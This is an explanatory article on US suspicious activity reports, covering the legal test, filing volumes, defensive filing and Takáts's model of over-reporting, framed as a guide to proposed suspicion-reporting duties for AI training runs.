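# Suspicious activity reports: how many are filed, how they are used, and what this implies for reports on AI training runs

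## What is a suspicious activity report?

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report in which a bank or other financial firm tells the authorities that a customer's activity may involve crime. Many countries call it a suspicious transaction report. In the United States, firms must file SARs under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), a 1970 law that Congress has amended several times. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Banks, casinos, securities brokers, insurers, money transmitters and several other kinds of firm file them.

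In a SAR, a bank reports activity that seems out of place and explains why. The bank does not have to establish that a crime took place, or say for certain which one; that is the job of police and prosecutors. Under some proposals for governing artificial intelligence, cloud companies would be asked to make a similar judgement about customers whose training runs (the computations that produce an AI model from data) look suspicious. Banks have worked under the present US system since 1996, so their record is a natural guide to what such a duty might produce.

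### Suspicion and thresholds

American banks also file currency transaction reports (CTRs), which require no judgement. A bank must file one when cash deposits or cash withdrawals by one person, or on that person's behalf, total more than $10,000 in a single business day, even if nobody finds the cash odd. The CTR is a threshold report, so a computer can work out when one is due, whereas the SAR is a suspicion report, which depends on the filer's judgement. Firms filed 21.5 million CTRs and 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*.

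A threshold is easy to obey and check, but it is also public. A customer with $27,000 in cash can deposit $9,000 on each of three days, and the bank does not have to file a CTR. Splitting deposits to avoid a CTR is called structuring, and it is an offence in itself, regardless of the amounts or the number of banks or days involved. The authorities depend on SARs to learn of it. Banks still have to use judgement in deciding when to file one. FinCEN and the bank regulators state in their joint *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR. The bank must have some reason to think that the customer meant to avoid the CTR.

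Before 1996 the two kinds of report overlapped. A bank that suspected a crime sent multiple copies of a criminal referral form to its regulator and several police agencies, and it could also tick a box marked "suspicious" on the CTR. FinCEN's *Simplified Reporting System Benefits Bankers and Law Enforcement*, the press release that announced the SAR, describes how one form and one database replaced six overlapping systems. The change also shifted emphasis away from routine cash reports. When the Treasury proposed the new rule in the Federal Register (1995), it argued that relying on those reports was neither adequate nor cost-effective, because many large cash transactions are innocent and many transactions that point to crime involve no cash.

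### The legal test

The current rule for banks is in the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. It covers completed and attempted transactions of at least $5,000, counting related transactions together. A bank must file if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

- The money comes from illegal activity, or the transaction serves to disguise money that does.
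- The customer designed the transaction to evade the requirements of the BSA.
- The transaction has no business or apparent lawful purpose, or is not the sort of thing this customer would normally do, and the bank has examined the available facts and knows of no reasonable explanation.

Banks objected to the words "reason to suspect" when the Treasury proposed the rule. FinCEN replied in its *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Requirement To Report Suspicious Transactions* (1996) that the words bring in a concept of due diligence. A bank that overlooked plain warning signs therefore cannot defend itself by saying that nobody on its staff suspected anything.

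The $5,000 minimum has exceptions. For money services businesses, such as firms that transmit money, the minimum is $2,000, according to the eCFR. Banks must report crimes by their own insiders whatever the amount, and the bank regulators' rules also require a report of any criminal violation of $25,000 or more even if the bank has no suspect. These minimums do not make the SAR a threshold report, because a $5,000 payment that nobody has reason to suspect does not require a SAR.

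### Why the rule does not define "suspicious"

The Treasury deliberately did not list the transactions that count as suspicious, and it explained why in the Federal Register. Commerce and laundering methods keep changing, so no list could be complete. Bank staff are also better placed than officials to notice a payment that makes no commercial sense for a particular customer. FinCEN added a third reason in the final rule. Most crimes involve a plainly unlawful act, whereas laundering consists of apparently lawful steps, such as opening an account or wiring funds, taken for an unlawful purpose. A skilled launderer will also split the steps between several banks so that none of them sees the whole scheme. A rule that required definite evidence of wrongdoing would therefore miss much of the laundering it was meant to detect.

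Several banks and trade associations disliked the third ground because they did not want to report transactions that they could not definitely link to a crime. FinCEN kept it but dropped a phrase about transactions that "vary from the normal methods of financial commerce" because the phrase gave banks too little guidance. It also dropped a comparison with the customer's "class of customer" because that might have led banks to compare groups by their personal characteristics, and it added the $5,000 minimum. At the time, FinCEN expected banks to file about 15,000 reports a year.

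The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected in *Financial Privacy, Reporting Requirements Under the Bank Secrecy Act* that the test was still extraordinarily broad. It argued that a $5,000 transaction is unusual for most customers and that most banks do not know the explanation for most of these transactions, so many or most innocent ones would qualify. This probably overstates what the rule demands, since a bank has to examine the facts before concluding that no reasonable explanation exists, and it will often find one. But the ACLU was right that the third ground requires no link to any particular crime. The number of innocent customers reported on this ground depends largely on how thoroughly each bank investigates and how much doubt it accepts.

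### One case, from alert to database

In an invented example, the owner of a small upholstery shop usually deposits about $2,000 in cash a week. In February the shop's account receives ten cash deposits of $8,000 to $9,500 each, made at four branches and totaling $87,000. Within days the owner wires most of the money to a trading company abroad that the shop has never dealt with.

The bank's monitoring software applies a set of rules to every account. One rule flags cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, just under the CTR threshold. This example comes from *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, a chapter of the manual that US bank examiners use. The manual is from the FFIEC, the council through which the federal bank regulators agree on common standards. On March 3 the rule produces an alert. An alert can also begin with a teller who notices something, or with a subpoena that shows the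 police are interested in a customer.

An analyst opens a case and looks for an ordinary explanation. The manual lists an inheritance, a gift and the sale of a house among the innocent events that can change a customer's usual pattern. The analyst reads what the owner told the bank about the business, compares the deposits with earlier years, and searches news and company records. The analyst finds nothing that explains the cash, and the foreign company does not seem to trade in fabric or furniture. On March 17 the analyst concludes that the activity meets the legal test.

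The bank has 30 calendar days from that conclusion to file, which gives it until April 16, or 60 days if it cannot yet identify a suspect. Under FFIEC guidance, the March 3 alert does not start this period, and the review need only be completed within a "reasonable period of time". So a report can reach FinCEN well over a month after the software first flagged the activity. If a scheme needs immediate attention, the bank must also telephone law enforcement at once.

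The analyst's recommendation goes to whoever makes the final decision, often a compliance officer or a committee. The manual calls this decision "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to test the bank's process instead of second-guessing each case. If the bank followed its own procedures and decided not to file, examiners should not criticise it unless the failure to file was significant or in bad faith. The manual also advises banks to document their reasons for not filing, but guidance issued by FinCEN and the regulators in October 2025 overrides this advice. It states that banks have no duty to document the decision, and that a short note is usually enough for those that choose to.

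In this case the bank files a report. The electronic form has fields for names, accounts and amounts, boxes for the type of activity, and a free-text narrative in which the bank explains what happened and why it looks wrong. For the upholsterer, the narrative would give the dates, branches and amounts of the ten deposits, the shop's usual takings, the wires abroad and the lack of any explanation. A muddled narrative can make a report useless to someone who has never seen the account. The bank keeps its supporting documents for five years and must give them to FinCEN, the police or its examiners on request, without a subpoena.

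The report enters FinCEN's database, which investigators and regulators at 464 federal, state and local agencies could search directly in 2025, according to FinCEN. Eight months later, a detective working on a drug case in another state might search for the foreign trading company and find the report on the upholsterer. If nobody ever searches for either name, the report has no effect.

Meanwhile, the rule leaves the bank to decide whether to keep the customer, though police sometimes ask it in writing to keep an account open so that they can watch it. If the deposits continue, the bank may file a follow-up report on continuing activity. Under FinCEN's optional timetable, the bank detects the activity on day 0, files on day 30, watches for another 90 days and files again by day 150, which for the upholsterer means August 14. In October 2000 FinCEN suggested repeat reports every 90 days, and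 over the years banks came to treat the suggestion as an obligation. The 2025 guidance says that it never was one, and that a bank may rely on its ordinary monitoring instead of a special review after each SAR.

### Secrecy and legal protection

The bank may not tell the upholsterer about the report. The ban covers the bank's directors, employees and agents, and extends to any information that would reveal that a SAR exists. If a party to a lawsuit subpoenas the report, the bank must refuse to produce it and inform FinCEN of the request. Under FFIEC guidance, a bank must also keep it confidential when it has not filed a SAR. Presumably this is because a bank that said "no" whenever it had filed nothing would reveal that a SAR existed whenever it declined to answer.

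The secrecy has limits. The bank can discuss the report with FinCEN, the police and its examiners, and can share it with certain affiliates within its corporate group. It can also disclose the underlying facts, such as the deposits themselves, as long as it does not reveal their connection to a SAR. Officials are under a similar ban, except when carrying out their official duties. The secrecy also means that innocent customers cannot correct mistakes in reports they do not know about.

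Federal law protects a bank and its staff from civil liability to anyone, including the person reported, for filing a suspicious activity report or for not telling that person about it. The protection also covers voluntary reports, including those on sums below $5,000. It does not protect a bank from criminal prosecution, as FinCEN pointed out in 1996, and a bank that fails to file a required report may face penalties.

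### Who reads the reports

A financial intelligence unit (FIU) is the national body that receives suspicion reports, and FinCEN is the American one. Under the international standard, an FIU receives reports, analyses them and passes on the results. The Egmont Group (2025), a network of FIUs, repeats this standard in its charter. Some FIUs are part of the judiciary and some are part of law enforcement. Others are independent administrative units that act as a "buffer" between banks and police, or hybrids of these types (Egmont Group, *Financial Intelligence Units*).

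What happens to a single report depends more on whether investigators can see it before the FIU selects it. Canada's FIU, FINTRAC, is at one extreme. In testimony from the 41st Parliament (2011–2015), reproduced on openparliament.ca, a FINTRAC official said that neither the police nor the security service had access to its database. According to other testimony on the site, police could not request information either. They could tell FINTRAC whom they were interested in, and FINTRAC then applied the legal test for disclosure itself. In such a system the unit's analysis is what adds value, as the Council of Europe's *Financial Intelligence Units* puts it, and a report that its analysts pass over goes no further. FinCEN does some analysis too, and sent out about 540 analytical reports in fiscal 2025, but it also lets investigators search the raw reports. A detective with a name can therefore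 find a report that no analyst thought important. But a report about someone whom nobody is investigating yet still needs a reader who is looking for new leads.

### False positives, false negatives and base rates

A bank that sorts customers into suspicious and unsuspicious will sometimes report innocent activity (a false positive) and sometimes fail to report criminal activity (a false negative). The expected number of each depends on the bank's skill and on the base rate, which is the share of all examined cases that are criminal.

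Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank has 100,000 customers and 100 of them launder money, a base rate of 0.1%. The bank reports 90% of the launderers and 2% of the innocent customers. It therefore files reports on 90 launderers and misses 10 (false negatives), and it also files reports on 1,998 innocent customers (false positives). About 4% of its 2,088 reports concern a launderer. If the base rate were 1% and the reporting rates stayed the same, the figure would be about 31%.

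So a low proportion of useful reports does not by itself show that a bank is careless. A false positive is not necessarily a breach of the rules either, since the law asks for reports of suspicion and a reasonable suspicion can turn out to be wrong. If the bank required stronger grounds before filing, it might report only 0.2% of innocent customers, but also only 60% of launderers. It would then send about 260 reports instead of 2,088, and nearly a quarter of them would concern a launderer, but it would miss 40 launderers instead of 10.

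## How many reports are filed, and by whom?

Firms filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, about 59 times as many as in 1997, the system's first full year. In the table below, the counts up to 2008 come from FinCEN's *The SAR Activity Review* (2009), and those for 2010 and 2013 come from its *SAR Stats* (2014). The 2019 count comes from its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), a notice about SAR paperwork. The last four rows are FinCEN's totals for fiscal years, which run from October to September.

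| Year | SARs |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 81,242 |
| 2000 | 163,184 |
| 2002 | 281,373 |
| 2003 | 507,217 |
| 2006 | 1,078,894 |
| 2008 | 1,290,590 |
| 2010 | 1,326,372 |
| 2013 | 1,640,391 |
| 2019 | 2,751,694 |
| Fiscal 2022 | 4.3 million |
| Fiscal 2023 | 4.6 million |
| Fiscal 2024 | 4.7 million |
| Fiscal 2025 | 4.8 million |

In 1997, banks filed more than five times the 15,000 reports a year that FinCEN had expected. The total number of reports more than quadrupled between 2002 and 2007. It fell from 1.29 million in 2008 to 1.28 million in 2009, which FinCEN described as the first yearly decline since 1996. Recent growth was fastest between 2019 and 2022 and has slowed since.

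### Why some sources give 4.1 million

Many articles give a lower total. For example, *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, puts the total for calendar 2025 at about 4.1 million. That figure comes from a search tool on FinCEN's website, also called SAR Stats. Fiscal 2025 and calendar 2025 overlap by nine months, so the different 12-month periods can hardly explain a gap of 700,000 reports.

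Jim Richards, a former head of financial crimes risk management at the bank Wells Fargo, told Simons (2025), in *SARs Report for 2024*, that the gap exists because the tool counts only original reports. He said that including follow-ups on continuing activity and corrected or amended reports would add another 20% to 22%. Butler (2026), in *More SARs, not better ones*, puts the follow-ups at roughly 15% of filings and the corrections at about 5%.

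FinCEN's own figures fit this explanation well. FinCEN received 4,367,197 SARs in calendar 2022, according to its 2024 notice, which has the same title as the 2020 one. The tool gave about 3.6 million for that year, according to Thomson Reuters Institute's *Suspicious Activity Reports Surge* (2023). The full count is therefore about 21% higher, within the range that Richards gave. The 2019 figures also fit. FinCEN classed about 85% of that year's 2,751,694 reports as originals, or about 2.3 million. Thomson Reuters Institute (2023) put the tool's 2022 total 57% above its 2019 total, which implies that the 2019 total was also about 2.3 million.

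It is less clear why the count leaves out follow-ups and corrections. Butler writes that follow-ups carry the identification number of the original report and so never appear as new filings. But FinCEN tells filers that a corrected or amended report receives a new number, so Butler's explanation cannot apply to corrections. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Report Statistics (SAR Stats)* (2020) describes the tool only as counting reports by their unique numbers and omitting fields with blank or unknown data. The 4.1 million is very probably a count of original reports, but the evidence for this is the arithmetic and Richards, not a statement by FinCEN.

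The two counts differ in trend as well as in level. In the tool, filings fell by about 8,000 in calendar 2024 and rose by 8% in 2025. The full count rose by about 2% in each of fiscal 2024 and 2025. The counts may diverge further after the October 2025 guidance on follow-ups. If banks now file fewer follow-ups, the full count could fall while the number of newly reported customers stays the same. Richards expects the guidance to leave the published numbers unchanged, but that can be true only of the tool's numbers.

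### Who files them

Banks and credit unions filed almost all SARs until 2002, when money services businesses were also required to file. Securities firms followed in 2003 and some insurers in 2006. By 2008 the share filed by banks and credit unions had fallen to 57%, and it was little different in 2025, at 53% of original reports, according to Forvis Mazars. In 2019, the year for which FinCEN published the most detail, banks filed slightly over half of all reports, money services businesses 33% and credit unions 7%.

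A small share of institutions files most SARs. In calendar 2022, 11,458 institutions filed at least one. FinCEN had more than 260,000 registered filers in fiscal 2022, but many of the others register to file different BSA reports. Of the 12,148 institutions that filed SARs in 2019, 56% filed fewer than ten, while fewer than 2% filed 81% of the total. Ten filers, six of them banks and four of them money services businesses, filed nearly half.

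The ten largest filers' share of SARs has since fallen. It was about 52% in fiscal 2022, 48% in fiscal 2023 (FinCEN, *Year in Review for FY 2023*, 2024) and 45% in fiscal 2024 (FinCEN, *Year in Review for FY 2024*). FinCEN received an average of 12,870 SARs a day in fiscal 2024, so the ten largest filers averaged about 580 a day each. Butler notes that the average community bank files fewer than one a week.

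Because of this concentration, a change of policy at one large bank can move the national total. But all of the growth between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2024 came from outside the top ten filers. The shares imply that the top ten sent about 2.2 million reports in fiscal 2022 and 2.1 million in fiscal 2024, while everyone else went from about 2.1 million to 2.6 million. The ten may not have been the same firms in both years. Butler's inference that trends depend almost entirely on a handful of institutions therefore goes too far for the latest growth.

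### What the reports concern

Firms can tick more than one type of activity on a report. Of the 4.6 million reports they filed in fiscal 2023, they ticked fraud on 1.75 million, money laundering on 1.63 million and structuring on 1.32 million. They ticked terrorist financing, which Congress had in mind when it widened the BSA in 2001, on about 1,500. The largest category, with 3.17 million reports, was "other suspicious activities", which covers a wide range of conduct, including the financial exploitation of elderly people.

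These figures are not comparable with the previous year's. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2022* (2023) lists 4.375 million reports under "other suspicious activities", more than the 4.3 million SARs that firms filed that year. FinCEN probably counted ticked boxes in FY 2022 and reports the year after, so the apparent fall in the money laundering figure, from 2.93 million to 1.63 million, may only reflect a change of method.

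### Counts and money

The number of reports is a poor measure of the sums involved. FinCEN's *Human Smuggling* (2026) covers 67,540 reports from 2023 to 2025 in which the filer ticked the box for human smuggling or used a key phrase from a FinCEN alert. Together they described about $4.9 billion in suspicious activity.

| Type of filer | Reports | Share of reports | Amount | Share of amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
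| Money services businesses | 65,238 | 97% | $519 million | 11% |
| Banks and credit unions | 2,075 | 3% | $3 billion | 61% |
| All others | 227 | 0.3% | about $1.4 billion | about 28% |

The amount in the last row is the total minus the first two amounts. The average report from a bank or credit union involved about $1.4 million, roughly 180 times the $7,961 average for money services businesses. The median for money services businesses was $3,560, below the $5,000 minimum for banks. Most of these firms' reports concerned people sending modest sums abroad. In 59% of them, the filer cited being unable to verify a family tie between sender and recipient. In nearly 7%, the customer had admitted that the money would help smuggle a friend or relative into the United States.

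Dollar totals, however, measure crime no better than counts do. FinCEN warns that the amounts can include lawful transactions, attempted payments, transfers between a customer's own accounts, double counting and typing errors. A follow-up report may repeat sums from an earlier one. The 227 reports in the last row average more than $6 million each, so a few huge or mistaken entries could account for much of that row's total.

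The same analysis contains some evidence that the number of reports responds to events. Reports of suspected smuggling fell by 62% in 2025, from 29,266 to 11,018. Illegal crossings at the southwest border also fell, and in May 2025 they were 93% lower than a year earlier. But three money services businesses filed 86% of that sector's reports, and one of them filed 43%, so a change in how one or two companies report could have contributed to the fall.

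### Other countries

In the United Kingdom, firms filed 316,527 SARs in 2012 and close to 900,000 in the year to March 2022, according to an article on JD Supra, a legal news site. The later figure is about 13 reports per 1,000 inhabitants, about the same rate as in the United States in 2022. Filings in both countries multiplied by about 2.8 over the decade, so causes specific to the United States, such as fraud against its pandemic relief programs, cannot fully explain the growth.

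The two countries' filings per head match partly by coincidence, because the countries count different things. In Britain, lawyers, accountants and estate agents must report suspicions, as banks must, and there is no general minimum like the American $5,000. A British firm may also file a report to ask for consent to go ahead with a transaction, which an American firm cannot do with a SAR.

Other national totals differ in similar ways. Germany, Italy and Canada require suspicion reports regardless of the amount. In the Netherlands, firms report "unusual" transactions, some under fixed criteria, and the FIU then declares some of these "suspicious". The Dutch intake therefore resembles a mix of American CTRs and SARs. A country where each report covers a single transaction will also show a higher total than one where a report covers months of activity on an account. A high national total may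 reflect any of these rules, and is not by itself a sign of more crime or less careful banks.

### Why the number has grown

New kinds of filer explain much of the early growth. Between 2002 and 2008 the American total rose by about 1,009,000 reports, and money services businesses contributed 526,000 of them. This slightly overstates their effect, since some had used the banks' form for part of 2002. New kinds of filer cannot explain the later growth, because banks and credit unions filed about three times as many reports in 2025 as in 2008, and so did all other filers combined. These figures may not show one new kind of filer, virtual currency exchanges. Butler thinks they are almost certainly behind the recent growth among money services businesses, but FinCEN's categories are too old to count them separately.

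Fraud was a large part of the surge in 2022. Reports that mentioned check fraud rose from about 350,000 in 2021 to 684,000 in 2022, while the tool's total rose by roughly 550,000. Check fraud could therefore account for up to three-fifths of that year's increase, though some of those reports also mentioned other suspicions that might have led to a filing anyway. The crime itself seems to have increased. Simons attributes the rise to criminal rings that steal checks from the mail and alter them, and Thomson Reuters Institute points to a similar increase in the fraud cases the FBI recorded.

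The growth in 2025 looks different. It does not fit a general wave of fraud, because several of the most common forms of fraud declined. In *2025 SAR Data Across Payment Systems*, an analysis for a payments association, Witchey found that reports of forgery, counterfeit instruments and identity theft each fell by 20% or more, while reports of money laundering rose by 15% and reports of structuring by 18%. Reports of some frauds did increase, notably the exploitation of elderly people, which rose by 27%.

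More payments should produce more reports even if criminals make up the same share of customers. CTRs provide a rough way to test this for cash, because they rise and fall with the number of large cash transactions. Between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2025, CTRs grew by about 4% and SARs by about 12%. The difference is clearer for checks. Americans write fewer of them each year, but Witchey found that check-related SARs had more than doubled since 2020. People do use wires and cards more, but the published totals don't show whether reports about them have grown faster than payments, because nobody can calculate a rate of reports per payment from those totals.

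Inflation has probably also increased the number of reports. The $5,000 minimum has not changed since 1996, while consumer prices have roughly doubled, so the duty to report now covers transactions that would once have been too small. Three of the organisations that commented on FinCEN's 2024 notice asked for a higher minimum for this reason, according to FinCEN's *Supporting Statement*. The effect is hard to estimate because firms may also report smaller sums voluntarily.

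Most of FinCEN's alerts, which tell firms what to look for, seem to have little direct effect on the total, though the human smuggling alert was an exception. FinCEN's counts of the reports citing each of seven alerts, advisories and notices from fiscal 2024 add up to about 2,200, out of 4.7 million reports. Some firms may act on an alert without citing it.

The totals are least helpful for judging the two remaining factors, automated monitoring and caution, which includes defensive filing. Firms sent about 85% of their 2019 reports in batches, a method that mostly suits large filers with automated systems. This shows that automation was already widespread, but not how many fewer reports firms would have filed without it. Richards expects filings to increase further because of AI agents that handle a case from first alert to finished report.

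Better software and greater caution would both raise the number of reports across many categories. Telling them apart would require knowing how many alerts each firm's software produced and what share of them the firm reported. If the number of alerts rose sharply but the share stayed the same, better software would be the more likely cause. A firm that began reporting a larger share of similar alerts probably became more cautious.

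## Why would a bank report activity it thinks is innocent?

A cautious bank may report activity that it thinks is almost certainly innocent, because failing to report a launderer would hurt it far more than reporting an innocent customer. Regulators call this defensive filing. A bank that fails to report a launderer may face a large penalty, criticism from its examiners and an order to recheck years of old transactions. Reporting an innocent customer takes a few hours of staff time. The customer will not learn of the report, and the law protects the bank from lawsuits over it.

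The penalties can be very large. In 2013 FinCEN fined TD Bank $37.5 million for not filing SARs on a Ponzi scheme run by a Florida lawyer, Scott Rothstein. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, imposed a concurrent penalty of the same size, and the Securities and Exchange Commission added $15 million. In October 2024 FinCEN imposed a record $1.3 billion penalty and four years of independent monitoring on the bank for later failures. The bank and its parent company also pleaded guilty in a criminal case and agreed to pay over $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

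FinCEN also fined securities firms in 2026. In March it fined the broker Canaccord Genuity, which had failed to file at least 160 SARs, $80 million, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and SEC Impose Historic Fine on Broker-Dealer for AML Violations*. In August it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million in a case involving hundreds of suspicious transactions that the firm had not reported accurately and on time, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS*. UBS also had to hire a consultant to check its past transactions for any it should have reported, and it may have to file more SARs as a result.

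A needless report costs a bank far less than a penalty for a missing one. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) cites a FinCEN estimate that a compliance officer needs between half an hour and three hours to complete a SAR. Suppose that three hours of staff time cost $300. Canaccord's penalty was at most $500,000 per missing report. With these figures, filing costs less than the expected penalty whenever the chance of a penalty exceeds 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,700. The $500,000 figure overstates the penalty for a single missing report, because FinCEN also penalised Canaccord for poor customer checks and weak controls. But even if the penalty were a tenth as large, filing would save the bank money whenever the chance of a penalty was above 0.6%.

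A bank that files a needless report bears almost none of the harm, which falls mostly on the people it reports and on investigators. Takáts recounts that a bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, for money laundering. Investigators lose time on needless reports, and each one makes the important reports a little harder to find.

### The cost of deciding not to file

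Closing an alert without filing a report also takes work. In 2006 FinCEN encouraged, but did not require, banks to record why they had decided not to file. *Remarks by Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence John K. Hurley* (2025) reports that banks were telling the Treasury they had to keep more and more of these records. An examiner might read such a record years later, perhaps after the police had arrested the customer, so a bank had reason to write it carefully. If writing the record takes as long as filing a SAR, the bank saves no time by not filing.

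Hurley, who oversees FinCEN and wants to reform the system, also criticised banks for "flooding the system with structuring data on businesses they know are legitimate". One example might be a restaurant that regularly deposits $9,000 in cash. The bank may know where the money comes from, but filing a SAR is safer for the bank than explaining why the deposits are innocent.

Under October 2025 guidance from FinCEN and the bank regulators, banks need not document a decision not to file a report. This should make it easier for them not to file, provided that examiners stop asking for the documentation. Hurley evidently saw the risk that examiners would keep asking, since he also promised to judge banks by how useful their reports are and not by an examiner's "subjective opinions".

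### Takáts's model

Takáts turned the imbalance between the two errors into a formal model, which appeared in a journal as Takáts (2011). The title refers to the fable of the boy who raised so many false alarms that nobody believed him when the wolf came. The model has two players, a bank and a government, and a single money transfer that may or may not be laundering. The bank wants to keep its own costs down. The government wants the benefit of prosecuting launderers, less what everyone spends on monitoring, reporting and investigation. Events happen in this order:

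1. Chance decides whether the transfer is laundering. Both players know how likely that is in general (the prior probability), but neither knows the truth.
2. The bank decides whether to monitor the transfer. If it does, it pays a monitoring cost and receives a signal, which is either high (suspicious) or low. The signal is right more often than not, and the probability that it is right is its precision. A bank that does not monitor receives no signal and cannot report.
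3. A bank with a signal decides whether to file a report, which has a cost of its own.
4. The government sees whether a report has arrived and chooses how hard to investigate. More effort gives it a better chance of discovering the truth, but each extra step costs more than the last.
5. If the government discovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

The government knows whether the bank filed a report but never sees the bank's signal, because Takáts assumes that a short report cannot convey everything the bank knows about its customer. The government cannot work out the signal afterwards either. It therefore cannot punish a bank for reporting a transfer that looked harmless, and the fine in step 5 is its only way to influence the bank. It can commit in advance to the size of the fine and the level of investigation.

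The best outcome is for the bank to monitor transfers and report only high signals. The fine must be large enough to make monitoring worthwhile, but small enough that the bank doesn't report low signals. A low signal does not prove that a transfer is innocent, so the bank always risks a fine by not reporting it. If that expected fine exceeds the cost of filing, the bank will report low signals too. It then files on every transfer, and the government learns nothing from receiving a report.

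### A worked example

Suppose the prior probability of laundering (α) is 0.1 and the precision of the signal (δ) is 0.9. A successful prosecution is worth 100 (V), a report costs the bank 1 (c) and monitoring costs it 0.5 (m). Investigation costs the government kI², where I is the probability that it discovers the truth and k is 50. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy, and the prior is much higher than any bank would expect among its ordinary customers.

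The bank receives a high signal for 90% of laundering and 10% of lawful transfers. The share of all transfers with a high signal is therefore

p = αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ) = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

Half of these transfers are laundering. Among the 82% with a low signal, the share that is laundering is

b = α(1 − δ) / (1 − p) = 0.01 / 0.82 = 1/82, or about 1.2%.

If the government thinks that a transfer is laundering with probability q, its best level of investigation is I = qV/(2k), which equals q when V is 100 and k is 50. So when the bank reports only high signals, the government has a 50% chance of discovering the truth about a reported transfer and a 1 in 82 chance (I₀) for an unreported one.

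By monitoring and reporting high signals, the bank avoids the fine on 90% of the laundering that passes through it. That saves it αδI₀ times the fine. It pays m for monitoring and, on average, pc for reports. Monitoring is therefore worthwhile if the fine is at least

(pc + m) / (αδI₀) = 0.68 × 82 / 0.09, or about 620.

Now consider a transfer with a low signal. The chance that it is laundering is 1 in 82, and if it is, the chance that the government finds out is also 1 in 82. A bank that stays silent will therefore pay the fine once in every 6,724 such cases, whereas a report costs 1 every time. So the bank stays silent only if the fine is at most

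c / (bI₀) = 82 × 82 = 6,724.

If the fine is 5,000, staying silent about a low signal costs the bank 0.74 on average, less than a report costs. If the fine is 8,000, silence costs 1.19, which is more than a report costs, so the bank reports the transfer even though it is almost 99% sure that nothing is wrong. The table compares the outcomes. Its last column shows the value of prosecutions minus the costs of monitoring, reporting and investigation, based on Takáts's welfare formula.

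| Fine | Transfers reported | Laundering prosecuted | Net benefit per transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% | 0.50 |
| 620 to 6,724 | 18% | 45% | 1.58 |
| Above 6,724 | 100% | 10% | −1.00 |

With a fine in the middle range, the bank reports 90% of laundering and the government uncovers half of that, or 45% of all laundering. Occasional discoveries of unreported laundering add about 0.1%. If the fine is above the upper limit, a reported transfer is no more likely to be laundering than any other, so the government goes back to investigating every transfer with a 10% chance of success, as it would if the bank had filed nothing. It prosecutes no more laundering than it would with no fine, although the bank spends 1.5 on each transfer.

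The table doesn't cover fines that are positive but well short of 620. Very small fines have no effect, because the bank would rather pay them than monitor. Just below 620, the model has no stable outcome in which each player always makes the same choice. When the bank files nothing, the government investigates everything more closely, which gives the bank a reason to start monitoring. Once the bank does, the government investigates unreported transfers less closely, and the bank no longer has a reason to monitor.

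### Three recommendations

Takáts argues that fines should be moderate because a bank in this position is an honest informant and not a criminal, so excessive fines distort what it tells the government without preventing any offence. The economist Gary Becker, by contrast, argued in 1968 for deterring crime with the maximum penalty. Takáts adds that a government unsure where the upper limit lies should err on the low side. In the example, no fine at all is better than a fine of 7,000.

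A second remedy is to charge the bank a fee for every report. A fee of 1 raises the bank's cost per report to 2 and moves the range of fines that produce useful reports from 620–6,724 to about 784–13,448. A fine of 10,000, previously far too high, would now work. The bank would still report high signals, because failing to report one would cost it about 61 on average. The fee makes the bank pay for reducing the value of other reports, an effect it would otherwise ignore. Takáts suggests returning the fees to the industry so that banks as a group need not lose money.

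The case for a fee becomes stronger as reports become cheaper to write. If software cut the cost of a report from 1 to 0.05 while monitoring still cost 0.5, no fine would produce useful reports. The bank would monitor only if the fine were at least 464, but it would report everything if the fine exceeded 336. If software also made monitoring cheaper, some fines would still work, but they would be lower. With both costs at a tenth of their original level, the fine would have to be between 62 and 672, and a government that kept its fine at 5,000 would receive a report on every transfer. Takáts warned in 2006 that technology might have this effect. AI agents that draft SARs make the warning more pressing, unless they also make banks much better at telling launderers from other customers. A more precise signal raises the upper limit on fines that work, to about 29,600 at a precision of 0.95.

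The same reasoning applies to the paperwork for unfiled reports, which is easy to add to Takáts's model. If recording a decision not to file costs the bank 0.5, filing costs it only 0.5 more than not filing. The upper limit falls by half, to 3,362, and the lower limit rises to about 993. If the record costs as much as the report, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor will make it report everything. By encouraging banks to record these decisions, even without requiring it, FinCEN may therefore have made defensive filing more attractive.

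Takáts finds, surprisingly, that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. Greater harm makes prosecutions more valuable, so the government investigates more, including transfers that the bank did not report. It is then more likely to discover a missed report, so the same fine gives the bank a stronger reason to report. If the value of a prosecution rises from 100 to 150, the range of fines that produce informative reports drops to about 413–4,483. A fine of 5,000, which used to fall within the range, now leads the bank to report every transfer. Takáts concludes that Congress may have made a mistake when it increased fines in the Patriot Act after September 11, 2001.

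This result depends on how the extra investigators spend their time. If they look only at transfers banks have already reported, missed reports become no easier to discover, and there is no reason to lower the fine. The recommendation is therefore less secure than the other two, which do not require the government to change how it investigates.

### How well the model fits real reports

The most important assumption is that a report is a bare yes or no. A real SAR contains names, amounts, dates and a narrative, and Hurley complained that the instructions for filling one in run to 170 pages. If the government in the example could read the signal in each report, a bank facing a fine of 8,000 would still report everything, but the government could put the low-signal reports aside and concentrate on the rest. It would prosecute 45% of laundering, the same share as with a moderate fine. The only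 loss would be the cost of the extra reports, and the net benefit would be 0.76 per transfer instead of −1.00. The collapse in the table therefore comes from the assumption that all reports look alike, not from the number of reports.

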